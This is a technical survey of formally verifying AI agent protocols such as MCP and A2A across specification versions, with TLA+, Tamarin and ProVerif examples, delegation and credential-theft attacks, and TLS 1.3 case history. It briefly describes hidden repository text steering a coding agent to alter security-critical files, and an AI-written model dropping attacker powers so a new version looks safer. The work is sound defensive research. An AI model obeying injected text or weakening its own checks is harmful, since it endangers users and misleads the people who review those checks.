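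Even identifying the right document to model can go wrong. In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang described ANP as the Agent Negotiation Protocol, a white paper with a minimal message format. In the June study, ANP is the Agent Network Protocol, which has its own identity system and end-to-end encryption. The studies appear to have modelled different documents, so comparing their ANP results would give the false impression that security improved greatly in three months.

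The next step is to turn each relevant sentence into a record. Take a change MCP made in July 2026, when it removed the option to resume a broken response stream. If a stream breaks, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol, the request is lost and "clients MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ID". In AgentThread's format, the records for this sentence would look roughly like this:

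```
clause
  source      2026-07-28 changelog, major change 9
  actor       client
  modality    MUST
  ambiguous   yes (had the server already acted?)

transition
  actor       client
  kind        Protocol
  trigger     response stream has broken
  writes      call := "sent"
  source      the clause above
  action      Reissue
```

The ambiguity flag is there because a "lost" request could mean either that the server dropped the work or that it finished the work and lost only the reply. A modeller would look in the full transport rules to find out which, but the rules may not settle it, because even a server that stops work when a stream breaks may notice the break too late.

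AgentThread turns an ambiguous clause into alternative steps, so that TLC explores each reading. Suppose the tool issues a refund:

```
Init       == call = "sent"     /\ refunds = 0
Execute    == call = "sent"     /\ call' = "executed" /\ refunds' = refunds + 1
BreakEarly == call = "sent"     /\ call' = "broken"   /\ refunds' = refunds
BreakLate  == call = "executed" /\ call' = "broken"   /\ refunds' = refunds
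Reissue    == call = "broken"   /\ call' = "sent"     /\ refunds' = refunds
Once       == refunds <= 1
```

With `BreakEarly` alone, `Once` holds. With `BreakLate`, TLC finds the path `Execute`, `BreakLate`, `Reissue`, `Execute`, in which the customer gets two refunds. In the old version, the client could reconnect and collect the first call's result if the server supported resumption. A modern server can still prevent the second refund by giving each refund its own number and refusing repeats. The request ID can't serve as that number because the client has to change it.

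`Reissue` is a protocol step because the specification calls for it. The two breaks are environment steps because connections can fail on their own. The double refund can therefore happen without an attacker.

People collect the sources, and software helps them draft the records. Validators reject any record whose quoted text doesn't appear in the source, which catches invented clauses but not misread ones. Once someone accepts the records, a compiler translates them into TLA+, turning triggers into conditions and state changes into primed variables. Properties that rest on a MUST become invariants, those that rest on a SHOULD become hardening checks, and missing requirements become findings that the protocol is underspecified.

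### Eleven checks on five protocols

Zheng and colleagues applied eleven checks to MCP, A2A and three other protocols. Of these three, the Agent Network Protocol connects agents that prove their identity cryptographically, the Agent Communication Protocol covers capabilities and agent lifecycles, and the Agent Client Protocol links code editors to coding agents. Of the 55 pairs of check and protocol, 35 produced a specification-level finding, ten passed, and ten did not apply or went unchecked.

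| Protocol | SDK version | Clauses | Transitions | Findings | Passes | Invariants TLC broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 1.26.0 | 37 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 7 of 9 |
| A2A | 0.3.25 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Agent Network Protocol | 0.7.2 | 16 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 1.0.3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 0.9.0 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 5 of 7 |

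Not every finding has a counterexample. TLC found violations of seven invariants in the MCP model, but MCP has ten findings. One of the ten is about joined protocols, so at least two others must have another basis, probably a gap in the clauses themselves. Such a finding is weaker because, according to the study, extracting clauses can reveal a missing requirement, but only a search shows that the bad state is reachable.

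Zheng and colleagues single out audit records and credential handling as gaps in all five protocols. In their matrix, consent and safe behaviour after errors also fail in all five. They rate a flaw in the Agent Client Protocol as the most severe single-protocol result. The protocol lets an agent write to any path on the user's machine and makes asking permission first optional, so hidden text in a code repository could lead the agent to change security-critical files.

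The study cites MCP version 2025-11-25. Both it and AgentRFC extracted 37 MCP clauses, although AgentRFC's bibliography cites a version three revisions older. Three revisions would probably have changed the number of clauses, so both studies probably worked from much the same text.

The A2A version is harder to identify because the bibliography cites the project's repository as of March 2026, without a version number, and A2A 1.0 came out that month. The SDK belongs to the 0.3 series, which suggests that the specification text did too.

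### A2A 1.0 as a state machine

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, modelled A2A 1.0.0 in much finer detail. They had a language model read the specification twice, once for definitions and once for sentences containing keywords such as MUST. After merging the results and checking them against the source, they had 929 statements, 283 of which described a state or a change of state. From those 283, they built a raw state machine with 38 states and 245 transitions. Removing duplicates and repairing gaps left 37 states and 76 transitions.

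The other 646 statements mostly specify which fields a message must or may contain. Leaving them out makes the machine easier to read, but many security changes between versions are changes to these fields. A version that added an issuer name to a message, for example, might produce the same machine as the version before. A comparison of versions should therefore use all the statements.

A language model then searched the machine for missing checks. The search assumed that every party obeys each MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, so the eleven confirmed vulnerabilities exist even under full compliance. In one of them, A2A ties each task to the client that created it but doesn't do the same for a *context*, the shared history behind several tasks. If Bob learns the identifier of Alice's context, he can start a task there and receive an answer based on her conversation.

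Modeling every party as fully compliant can hide regressions between versions. If a new version weakens a MUST to a SHOULD, every party in the model still obeys it, so the change has no effect on the model. AgentThread's labels are better suited to finding this kind of regression.

Five searches produced seventeen candidates. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the remaining sixteen by hand. They confirmed eleven, found one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. Leaving out the duplicate gives a precision of 11/15, or 73.3%.

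As a baseline, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine. Two runs produced nine candidate attacks, but none passed the same verification, mostly because Claude had overlooked rules that blocked them. This is a small test of one language model, and newer ones may do better unaided. But the pipeline's later stages also used Opus 4.6, so the result still supports building the formal model first.

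### How far to trust an extracted model

The 73.3% figure is the share of vulnerability reports that were correct, not the accuracy of the state machine. Roughly one report in four was wrong even after an automated check designed to catch such mistakes, so a person has to review each one. The figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only fifteen reports, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 48% to 89%.

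Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws found. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires 100% recall. The calculation therefore counts only flaws that the pipeline proposed, so it doesn't measure how many the pipeline missed.

When checking whether a guarantee survives a version change, leaving out a step that the specification allows is a more serious modelling error than leaving out one of its rules. Without the step, the checker may report that a guarantee holds when it doesn't, and nobody has a reason to investigate. A missing rule causes a false alarm, which someone then investigates.

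The researchers' test on PSMBench, a benchmark of 14 protocols with manually validated state machines, gives a better idea of this risk. Their pipeline recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. It produced 804 transitions overall, partly because the specifications describe more behaviour than the benchmark's diagrams. A model missing 87 known transitions can help find possible attacks to check, but it is a poor basis for a proof until someone has compared it with the specification.

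### Delegation before and after A2A 1.0

Both studies found problems with delegation in A2A, which makes it tempting to read them as a before-and-after comparison.

| | AgentThread | A2ABreak |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Probably 0.3 | 1.0.0 |
| Search | TLC on a model with 6 transitions | Language model on 76 transitions, then human review |
| Guarantee | No agent passes on more authority than it received | A request for credentials shows who made it and for whom |
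| Result | Fails | Fails |

In Zheng and colleagues' counterexample, one agent delegates a capability to another, and an attacker then passes it on beyond the second agent's original grant.

The counterpart in version 1.0 involves a chain of agents. A user gives a task to agent A, which passes it to agent B, and B passes it to agent C. C needs a credential and returns `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The signal travels back to the user without naming C or describing the chain, so the request appears to come from A. If the user supplies the credential and B is malicious, B can keep and reuse it. Lotfi and colleagues checked this flaw with a separate TLA+ model that included A2A's existing protections, and TLC still found a counterexample. Adding a signed record of the delegation chain removed the counterexample.

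Together, the results suggest that version 1.0 did not fix delegation, but they don't show that the same flaw persisted. One guarantee limits how much authority is delegated and the other requires a record of where that authority came from, so a protocol could satisfy either one and break the other.

Agent cards show how such a comparison can mislead. A2A passes AgentThread's check on capability claims, while A2ABreak lists unverified skill claims among the flaws of 1.0. These findings don't show a regression, because they concern different properties. AgentRFC defined the check as whether a claim is cryptographically bound to the agent that made it, while A2ABreak's finding is about whether the claim is true. A signed card can pass the check and still contain a false claim. A proper comparison would extract records from both texts by one method and test the same invariants on each.

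### Computing the difference between two versions

Neither study compares versions in this way, but AgentThread's records contain most of what such a comparison needs. Each record's actor, action and object can serve as its key, for instance (client, validate, issuer). Keys found only in the new version mark added clauses, and keys found only in the old version mark removed ones. When a key occurs in both, the modality shows whether the requirement became stronger or weaker. Adding a permission has the opposite effect to adding a requirement, since a new MAY gives programs more freedom.

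The next task is to find the properties that each change touches. A property *P* needs another check if

sources(*P*) ∩ changed clauses ≠ ∅, or writes(changed steps) ∩ reads(*P*) ≠ ∅.

The second condition is necessary because properties written for an earlier version can't cite clauses added later. It must also cover indirect effects, where a changed step writes one variable and another step copies that value into a variable that *P* reads.

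The table applies this to the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It draws on the old MCP page about connection lifecycles, the changelog, and the tools pages for versions 2025-11-25 and 2026-07-28.

| Clause | Change | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization must come before anything else | Removed | Guarantees that relied on an agreed version and known capabilities |
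| List results must state whether shared caches may store them | Added | Secrecy between users |
| Tool schemas may use any keyword of the JSON Schema standard | Loosened | Input validation and resource limits |
| A person should be able to refuse a tool call | Same wording | Consent |

The caching clause interacts with another rule, which lets a server show each user only the tools that their permissions allow. If the server marks such a list as public, a shared cache could give Alice's list to Bob. No property written for the old version mentions the caching field, but the cache changes what Bob can learn, so the second condition selects the secrecy property.

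Although the wording of the consent clause is unchanged, it is now unclear whether the user should also confirm the repeated call that carries answers to a modern server's questions. Comparing the wording alone would miss this ambiguity, so the comparison also has to flag clauses whose terms, here "tool call", now cover different messages.

Changelog headings are a poor guide to which changes matter. The July changelog lists the issuer check and the looser schemas as minor changes. It also uses "Clarify" for the rule that ties stored credentials to one issuer, although that rule contains two MUSTs and a MUST NOT. The previous Model Context Protocol changelog uses the same word for the requirement that servers return 403 for requests with an invalid Origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request. A comparison should take each requirement's modality from the specification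 text and ignore the changelog heading.

Renaming creates false differences. A program that matches exact strings would report A2A's change from `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING` as one state removed and another added. In the PSMBench results, A2ABreak's average transition recall was 48% with exact string matching and 70% when a language model matched names by meaning. MCP's move from sessions to handles is harder to match because a handle replaces only part of what a session did, and someone has to decide which clauses correspond.

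The money and labor needed to build a model are no longer much of an obstacle. Building the A2A state machine cost $34.67 in language-model fees, while an earlier project on mobile networks needed about 2,800 hours of expert annotation. But two runs of a language model on the same text may produce different records, and the comparison would count those differences as changes to the protocol. It is safer to keep the old records wherever the text is unchanged and extract new ones only for the edited passages. Running the extraction twice on one version would also show how much of a reported difference comes from the language model rather than the specification.

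### Change requests in mobile phone standards

Mobile networks offer a precedent for tracking changes clause by clause. 3GPP, the consortium behind the 2G to 5G standards, requires a change request form for changes to a published draft or standard. The form has fields for the clauses and other specifications affected, and for the consequences of rejecting the change. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2022), Chen, Tang and colleagues studied an archive of 414,488 of these requests. They trained a classifier that identified 1,270 as relevant to security, with a precision of 91.6%.

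About 71% of these requests reported design errors, and the rest reported presentation problems, such as missing details. In all, 118 requests reported inconsistent text. Nearly all of these inconsistencies were within one specification or between general requirements and the detailed protocols that implement them. Only about ten were between releases or between generations such as 4G and 5G. For example, one release required a sequence number to be reset and another did not, which could allow replay attacks. These counts include only reported problems, so they don't show how common such mismatches are.

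The field for other affected specifications was empty in most change requests. When a change clashed with another document, a company other than the one that proposed it usually found the clash. This is a good reason to compute the affected properties from the records instead of asking the person who proposes a change to list them.

Fixes also created new gaps. A 2016 request proposed a hash to stop attackers from forcing phones onto weaker security. A second request, in May 2017, added the missing instructions for calculating it. According to a third request that November, the rule left messages without the hash unchecked. MCP's issuer rule leaves a similar gap.

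3GPP publishes change requests as soon as members submit them. Chen and colleagues found that security-relevant requests against finished standards were public for an average of 58 days before the specification changed. Fixes took much longer to reach devices. One flaw that 3GPP corrected in 2009 was still present in a Nexus 6P phone more than eleven years later, so a model of the old version can stay relevant long after the specification changes.

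### When the model is wrong

A counterexample may reveal a flaw in the protocol or a mistake in the model. Zheng and colleagues sort counterexamples into three groups before testing any software. *Spec-Fail* means the specification permits the unsafe behaviour. *Model-Fail* means the modeller introduced behaviour the specification doesn't support, and *Ambiguity-Fail* means the specification doesn't determine what should happen.

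The refund example would start as an Ambiguity-Fail. If the transport rules allow a server to finish its work before the stream breaks, the example would become a Spec-Fail. If they require servers to recognize a repeated refund and the model left that rule out, it would be a Model-Fail. The four A2ABreak reports that reviewers rejected had this last kind of mistake, because each left out a rule that blocked the attack.

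Modelling an ambiguous sentence as alternative steps can cause false alarms, because TLC may check runs in which a server switches readings partway through, although a real server would stick to one. The modeller can prevent this by adding a variable that fixes the reading in the starting state and never changes. Each party needs its own variable, since two companies may read the same sentence differently and both believe they conform.

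Triage starts from counterexamples, and a model with too few behaviours produces fewer of them, so its mistakes never reach a reviewer. The witness runs used to detect vacuous properties also help find these mistakes. If the checker can't find a run with an ordinary successful tool call, or one in which the user declines a confirmation, the model is missing behaviour that the protocol allows.

If the modeller misreads an unchanged clause the same way in both versions, both models contain the mistake and comparing them does not reveal it. If the modeller misreads the clause in only one version, the mistake looks like a change in the protocol. Reusing records for unchanged text prevents these false changes but makes shared mistakes more likely, so each reused record needs at least one careful check against its source.

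## Re-checking the model when the specification changes

A verifier can rerun the checks given a model of each version and a list of the properties a change affects. How much a passing check proves depends on the tool and the limits of the model.

### How TLC finds the shortest counterexample

Suppose a tool pays a refund after the user confirms it. In legacy MCP, a server normally accepts each approval once, but a modern server that keeps no list of used `requestState` values may accept the same approval twice. In the model below, `q` is the state of the question, `paid` counts refunds, and `\in` means "is one of".

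```
Init    == q = "none" /\ paid = 0
Ask     == q = "none" /\ q' = "open" /\ paid' = paid
Approve == q = "open" /\ q' = "approved" /\ paid' = paid
Expire  == q \in {"open", "approved"} /\ q' = "expired" /\ paid' = paid
PayOld  == q = "approved" /\ q' = "used" /\ paid' = paid + 1
PayNew  == q = "approved" /\ q' = "approved" /\ paid' = paid + 1
Once    == paid <= 1
```

The old version uses `PayOld` and the new one `PayNew`. The other steps are the same.

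TLC keeps a queue of states to examine and a record of states it has already seen. It takes a state from the front of the queue, works out every state one step away, discards those in the record, checks the invariant in the rest and adds them to the back of the queue. For the new version, the search runs like this:

| Steps from the start | New states (`q`, `paid`) | `Once` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, 0 | Holds |
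| 1 | open, 0 | Holds |
| 2 | approved, 0 and expired, 0 | Holds |
| 3 | approved, 1 | Holds |
| 4 | expired, 1 and approved, 2 | Fails in the second |

TLC records which state each new state came from, so when `Once` fails it can trace the path from the start through `Ask`, `Approve`, `PayNew` and `PayNew`. No shorter path exists, because TLC has already examined every state reachable within three steps. (If several threads share the search, TLC doesn't examine states strictly in order of distance from the start, and the trace may be slightly longer than necessary.) For the old version, the queue is empty after five states and TLC reports no violation. The modeller has to turn off TLC's deadlock check first, because by default TLC treats a state with no next step as an error, and here an expired question is a proper ending.

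TLC stops at the first violation it finds, so Zheng and colleagues checked each invariant in a separate run. That way, a violation of one property could not prevent TLC from finding violations of the others.

### What a pass within bounds proves

In the new version `paid` can grow forever, so if the invariant held, the search would never end. Modellers avoid this by setting limits. With a limit of three operations, TLC would examine five states of the new version and report no violation. It reports the same for the old version, also after five states, so comparing the reports would not reveal that one version pays twice.

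Zheng and colleagues limit each run to 12 operations, and their MCP model has three sessions, three tools and eight messages. A pass for MCP therefore proves that no run within those limits breaks the invariant. The model could still have a flaw that appears only with a thirteenth operation or a fourth session.

Zheng and colleagues defend the small numbers as enough for the attacks they report. The Snyk Labs attack, for example, needs one tool on each server, and larger numbers would mostly add rearrangements of the same events. This is a good defence of the counterexamples but a much weaker defence of the checks that passed, since nobody knows how many sessions an undiscovered flaw needs. Zheng and colleagues describe TLC as a bounded counterexample generator and warn against reading their results as proofs for unbounded systems.

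The same message limit may not cover two versions equally. A legacy MCP handshake takes three messages: `initialize`, the reply, and a notification that the client is ready. If each tool call takes two more, a limit of eight messages leaves room for two calls in the legacy version and four in the modern one, which has no handshake. Limiting the number of tool calls, and letting each version use as many messages as it needs, gives a fairer comparison.

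A proof by induction removes the limit on steps. It needs an *inductive invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. `Once` isn't inductive, even for the old version. It holds in the state "approved, 1", which the old version never reaches, but a payment from there would bring the total to two. A stronger condition works:

```
Ind == (q = "used" /\ paid = 1) \/ (q # "used" /\ paid = 0)
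```

The proof for the old version has five parts, one for `Init` and one for each of the four steps. The new version only replaces `PayOld` with `PayNew`, so the verifier has to redo that part and the other four carry over. The new part fails because `PayNew` leads from "approved, 0" to "approved, 1", where `Ind` is false. After such a failure, a different inductive invariant might still prove the guarantee, but none can here because TLC's four-step trace violates it.

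This is the best case for proof reuse, but it requires finding `Ind`, which is easy with two variables and often very hard in a realistic model.

### Proofs for any number of sessions

Tamarin describes a protocol as rules that consume and produce *facts*. An ordinary fact disappears when a rule uses it. A fact marked with an exclamation mark is permanent, and rules can use it any number of times. The refund protocol then becomes two short models that share one property, which Tamarin calls a *lemma*:

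```
rule ApproveOld: [ Fr(~x) ] --[ Approved(~x) ]-> [ Ok(~x) ]
rule PayOld:     [ Ok(x) ]  --[ Paid(x) ]->      [ ]

rule ApproveNew: [ Fr(~x) ] --[ Approved(~x) ]-> [ !Ok(~x) ]
rule PayNew:     [ !Ok(x) ] --[ Paid(x) ]->      [ ]

lemma once: "All x #i #j. Paid(x)@i & Paid(x)@j ==> #i = #j"
```

`Fr` gives each refund a number that has not been used before. The lemma states that two payments of the same refund must be the same event. To check it, Tamarin assumes a violation and works backwards. In the old model, two payments would need two `Ok` facts for one refund number, but `ApproveOld` produces only one, so the lemma holds for any number of refunds and users. In the new model, Tamarin finds one approval followed by two payments, because the exclamation mark allows the same `Ok` fact to be used more than once.

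No program can settle every question this general, so Tamarin may run forever. A user can then guide the proof by hand or add *helper lemmas*, intermediate results that later proofs can use.

ProVerif translates the protocol into rules of the form "an attacker who knows A and B can learn C". It needs less help than Tamarin and has built-in support for showing that an attacker can't tell two runs apart, but it is weaker on changing state. Because its rules can apply any number of times, it may fail to distinguish `Ok` from `!Ok`, and then either report an attack that can't happen in a real run or stop without an answer. It can also fail to terminate. *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif* (2026) describes a way to try one model in both tools.

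Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, reviewed 53 studies that used these tools between January 2022 and April 2025. About 27% used Tamarin. Authentication came up 38 times, while accountability, the property closest to an audit record, came up only seven times. Anyone who wants to prove that an agent protocol leaves a usable audit trail will therefore find few worked examples.

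Neither tool interprets natural language. A prover treats a web page that tells an agent to send out the user's files as a symbol like any other, so the modeller has to add the step in which the agent obeys it, as in the TLC models. Symbolic attackers also can't exploit weak algorithms or the timing of replies. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) lists both exclusions for Tamarin.

### Symbolic models of MCP and A2A

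*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) presents a small Tamarin model of session hijacking in MCP. In the model, the server accepts any request whose session identifier matches a stored one. Tamarin found both attacks that the researchers were looking for. In one, the attacker puts a message into the queue for someone else's session, and in the other, the attacker impersonates the session's owner.

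A "verified" result in Tamarin can mean that an attack is possible. Tamarin marked two lemmas as verified, both of which state that an attack is possible, and marked a third as false, which states that the server accepts only authorized requests. A team that re-runs such a model after a revision should therefore record the expected result for each lemma.

This model covers only legacy traffic. Version 2026-07-28 has no session identifiers, so both attack lemmas would be trivially false unless someone rewrote the attack so that Bob presents Alice's handle.

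*MCPSec*, described on its project page as the first ProVerif-based security model of MCP, is broader, covering initialization, tool discovery, OAuth 2.1 and connections to several servers. It also includes eight practical attacks written with the Python SDK. The page announces proofs with and without proposed defences but gives no results. Because the model includes the initialization step, at least that part of it is based on the legacy protocol.

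The formal work on A2A described so far uses state machines. Lotfi and colleagues have published their models, including the TLA+ model of the delegation flaw, so others can adapt them to later versions.

All of this work is at an early stage. The MCP session model demonstrates a single flaw, and *MCPSec* does not yet report what was proved. Neither provides an established proof for one version that a verifier could build on when checking the next.

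### What to run after a revision

With TLC, there is little reason to re-run only the affected properties. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, every failed check took less than five minutes. Passing checks take longer because TLC has to search every state within the model's limits, but this takes computer time rather than a person's. The list of affected properties is more useful for deciding which results a person should read closely and which hand-guided proofs to repair first.

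Known attacks need a separate check. If an old attack no longer appears, the new version may have fixed it, or the new model may have lost a step that the attack used. To find out which, the verifier removes the fix from the new model and checks whether the attack returns.

| With the protection | Without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The protection stops the attack |
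| Passes | Passes | Something else stops the attack, or the model can't express it |
| Fails | Fails | The protection doesn't work |
| Fails | Passes | One of the models is wrong, since removing a restriction can only add behaviour |

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, has a set of TLA+ models that work this way. Its *Formal Verification (Security Models)* lists 18 runs that should pass and 17 that should fail. In one pair, which covers approvals for running commands, TLC should find no replay when approval tokens are single-use, but should find one in the faulty counterpart. Developers currently run the models by hand and keep them in a separate repository from the code, so the two can stop matching without anyone noticing.

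A third kind of run serves as a witness that legitimate use is still possible. Li and colleagues included one in a model of GitHub Actions, a service that builds and deploys software. They compared three rules for choosing which build output to deploy. Matching by name let an attacker substitute the output of another workflow run. Requiring the output to come from the workflow run that triggered the deployment stopped this attack, but the rule still accepted a run started from an outsider's copy of the project. Checking the repository and branch as well stopped both attacks, and a further lemma showed that a legitimate deployment could still go through. Two versions of an agent protocol could be checked the same way, with one list of lemmas for both.

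Proofs are harder to reuse selectively. Tamarin works backwards from a goal and checks every rule that could have produced a given message. A new rule that sends a message can therefore add a case to almost any proof, even if all the old rules are unchanged. Re-proving only the lemmas whose assumptions changed is sound only if those assumptions include the complete list of rules. The verifier should have Tamarin re-prove everything it can automatically and save human effort for the lemmas where that fails. If a helper lemma is false, every proof that used it has to be redone as well.

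### TLS 1.3, draft by draft

The fullest record of this kind of work comes from TLS 1.3, whose designers also had to deal with a specification that kept changing. They began drafting it in 2014 and invited researchers to analyse it before release. The results don't carry over to agent protocols, because TLS has fixed messages and no language model.

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled draft 10 in Tamarin. They proved that the draft kept session keys secret and authenticated the parties, for any number of connections. The working group also planned to let a server ask for the client's certificate after the connection was running. When the researchers added this mechanism to their model, Tamarin found an attack.

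Alice is a client, Bob is a server, and Charlie is an attacker whose own server Alice uses.

1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each connection leaves behind a shared key for resuming it later.
2. Alice resumes her connection. Charlie resumes his at the same time and copies the random values across, so both handshakes contain the same values. Only the `Finished` messages differ, because they depend on the shared keys.
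3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a client certificate. Bob requests one, and Charlie passes the request to Alice.
4. Alice signs a hash of her handshake. The hash leaves out the `Finished` messages, so it is also the correct hash for Charlie's connection to Bob. Charlie forwards the signature, and Bob accepts him as Alice.

Draft 11 added the `Finished` message to what the client signs, which blocks the attack. Someone had already proposed this change, but the working group hadn't realized that security depended on it.

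The proofs for draft 10 were correct, and the planned mechanism did not change the existing handshake, but it added a step that made the attack possible. A check limited to properties whose source clauses had changed could have missed the attack.

The proofs lagged behind the drafts. The researchers reported the attack in October 2015. By February 2016, Cremers and colleagues had updated the model to draft 11 and were "half-way" through the proofs. By May, their conference talk listed draft 13 as the next to verify.

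In 2017, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues used a largely new model to analyze draft 21 in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*. The protocol had changed so much by then that they called it effectively a very different one.

| | Draft 10 model | Draft 21 model |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent before the handshake ends | Client needs a longer-lived key value from the server | Client needs a key shared in advance |
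| Late client authentication | Added as an experiment | Part of the protocol |
| Client's opening message | A random value and one placeholder for everything else | Separate fields, as in the specification |

The work took about three months, most of it spent writing helper lemmas that Tamarin could prove automatically. After that, proving the whole model took about a week. Loading the model needed more than 10 GB of memory, and a proof could use 100 GB. One automatically generated proof was almost a million lines long. Checking finished proofs took about a day.

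The helper lemmas also made updates easier. When a draft changed, Tamarin could re-prove large parts automatically, so the researchers didn't have to start again. They also published a copy of the specification, annotated to show which rule modelled each passage and what they had left out. They used these notes to find the parts of the model that each new draft affected. AgentThread's source links would allow something similar for MCP.

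The 2017 analysis covered six of the eight security properties that the specification lists. It left out the protection of identities and also downgrade protection, which would have required a model of older TLS versions. (Bhargavan and colleagues did consider downgrades to TLS 1.2 in their ProVerif models of draft 18.)

Re-checking the model also revealed a new problem: a server can ask for a client's certificate, reject it and carry on with the connection, and the client has no way to know. The client might then send sensitive data that the server stores in an insecure log. The researchers found this after adding a variable to each party for whether it considered the client authenticated. Re-running the draft 10 lemmas would not have revealed the problem, because it broke none of the stated requirements. The working group left the matter to applications.

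Others have kept using the model. *TLS 1.3 Tamarin Model* documents a version that matches the final standard, with a few restrictions. Another group adapted the model to KEMTLS, a variant of TLS that replaces the handshake signatures with a different kind of public-key operation. They automated the whole proof and found some inconsistencies in the model they started from. According to *KEMTLS TLS13Tamarin*, proving every lemma takes 1 day and 18 hours on a machine with 80 processor cores and 192 GiB of memory.

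### Checking the patch itself

The designers of TLS changed the next draft in response to an attack, whereas *A Formal Analysis of SCTP* (2024), by Jacob Ginesin and colleagues, started with an existing fix. SCTP is a transport protocol, an alternative to TCP. A vulnerability published in 2021 let an attacker who couldn't see the traffic shut down a connection by sending packets with a forged sender address. The maintainers had patched it, but it was unclear whether the patch was sufficient or had introduced another vulnerability.

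The researchers modelled the protocol in the model checker Spin and confirmed that it had ten required properties when no attacker was present. They then used a tool to search automatically for attacks by four kinds of attacker, from an outsider who can only forge packets to one who controls the connection. The tool found the known vulnerability in the unpatched model. In the patched model, it found neither that attack nor any new ones.

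The pass on the patched specification is convincing because the model first reproduced the attack, which shows that it contains the steps the attack needs. The pass still holds only for that finite model and the chosen attackers. The study also found a passage in the patched specification that allowed an insecure reading, and proposed a correction, since an implementer could have followed the text and still built something unsafe.

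### The cost of keeping proofs current, and what AI changes

MCP now plans a new version every six months. A three-month effort like the one for TLS would fit into that interval, especially if it started from the release candidate, but specialists would have to spend half of every year on it. It therefore matters a good deal how much of the work AI can take over.

Writing helper lemmas and searching for proofs took up most of the three months spent on TLS 1.3, and they are also the safest tasks to automate. Tamarin checks every step of a finished proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. A bad helper lemma wastes computer time, but it can't make a false guarantee look true as long as Tamarin has to prove the lemma too. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) applies reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to the proof search.

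Writing the formal model is riskier, because Tamarin can't check whether it matches the specification. Li and colleagues tested four language models on 18 protocols in June 2026. Each language model turned a plain-English description into a structured summary of the messages, checks, attacker powers and goals. After a person corrected the summary, the language model used it to write a formal model for Tamarin.

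| Language model | Models Tamarin accepted | Models with the expected results | Corrections to the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 1,302 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 1,593 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 1,621 |

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 shows how quickly this is improving. But many of the 18 protocols are textbook examples whose analyses have been public for years, and a new revision of MCP would probably be harder.

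A result that looks correct could also come from a weaker model. The researchers compared GPT-5.5's models with models experts wrote by hand. Agreement was best on where values come from, with an F1 score of 0.71, and worst on the checks a party makes before trusting a message, at 0.48. Some differences are harmless, since a protocol can be modeled in many ways, but others are not. For one simple protocol, the messages matched perfectly, but the generated model left out repeated sessions and the attacker's ability to steal long-term keys. In the generated model of EDHOC, a key-exchange protocol for small devices, a single process played both parties and verified its own signature, with no attacker in between.

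If an AI system left key theft out of only the newer version's model, more lemmas would pass and the new version would look safer. The attacker's rules and the lemmas should therefore stay in a separate file that the AI system can't edit, so it can change only the protocol's own rules. When Li and colleagues repair a generated model, they similarly let software fix syntax by itself, but moving an event, adding a check or changing the attacker's powers has to go back to a person.

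To direct that person's attention, they score each field *f* of the summary:

priority(*f*) = max(1 − evidence(*f*), 1 − consistency(*f*)) × impact(*f*).

Evidence measures how directly the source text supports the field, consistency measures how well the field fits the others, and impact measures how much a mistake would affect the result. All three run from 0 to 1. The KEMTLS description states that the server sends its certificate in the "same flight" (batch) as its opening message. The language model put both into one unencrypted message, although the certificate should be sent separately and encrypted. The field for that message scored well on evidence because everything in it appeared in the source. The fields for the checks that followed had no evidence and the highest impact, so their priority was 1, and reviewing them revealed the mistake. After the correction, all five lemmas gave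 the expected results. The score would not have directed the reviewer to the mistake if the later checks had also seemed well supported.

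## Version negotiation and the theory of downgrade attacks

Separate proofs for two versions don't cover how programs that support both choose between them. The programs usually choose in their first messages, before they have authenticated anything. Authenticating first is hard because the version determines which keys and algorithms will authenticate the messages.

An attacker on the network can delete the new version from the client's list, so that the server treats the client as if it supported only the old version. Suppose the new version adds a guarantee, such as MCP's check on who issued a login code. Two programs that support this guarantee can then end up without it, even if each version meets every guarantee in its own specification.

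### A signed agreement on the wrong option

*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a *Diffie-Hellman exchange*. Each party sends a public value computed in an agreed mathematical group, and both derive the same secret from the two values. Nobody else can compute the secret if the group is strong, but an attacker with enough computing power can compute it if the group is weak.

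One example adds an opening message to SIGMA, an established key-exchange protocol. In this message, A lists the groups it supports, and B then picks one.

```
A        -> attacker : groups [strong, weak]
attacker -> B        : groups [weak]
B        -> A        : use weak; B's public value
A        -> B        : A's public value; A signs (weak, both values)
B        -> A        : B signs (weak, both values)
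```

Both signatures are genuine and cover the same group, but neither covers A's original list, which is the only thing the attacker changed. The attacker can now compute the secret and read the connection's traffic.

### What downgrade resilience requires

Bhargavan and colleagues define downgrade security by comparing the outcome of a negotiation with the outcome the parties would have reached without an attacker. Each party starts with a *configuration*, which contains the versions, algorithms and keys it accepts and its preferences among them. The negotiation produces a *mode*, which includes the version, the algorithms and the parties' identities. The function Nego takes the two configurations and returns the mode the parties would choose if nobody interfered.

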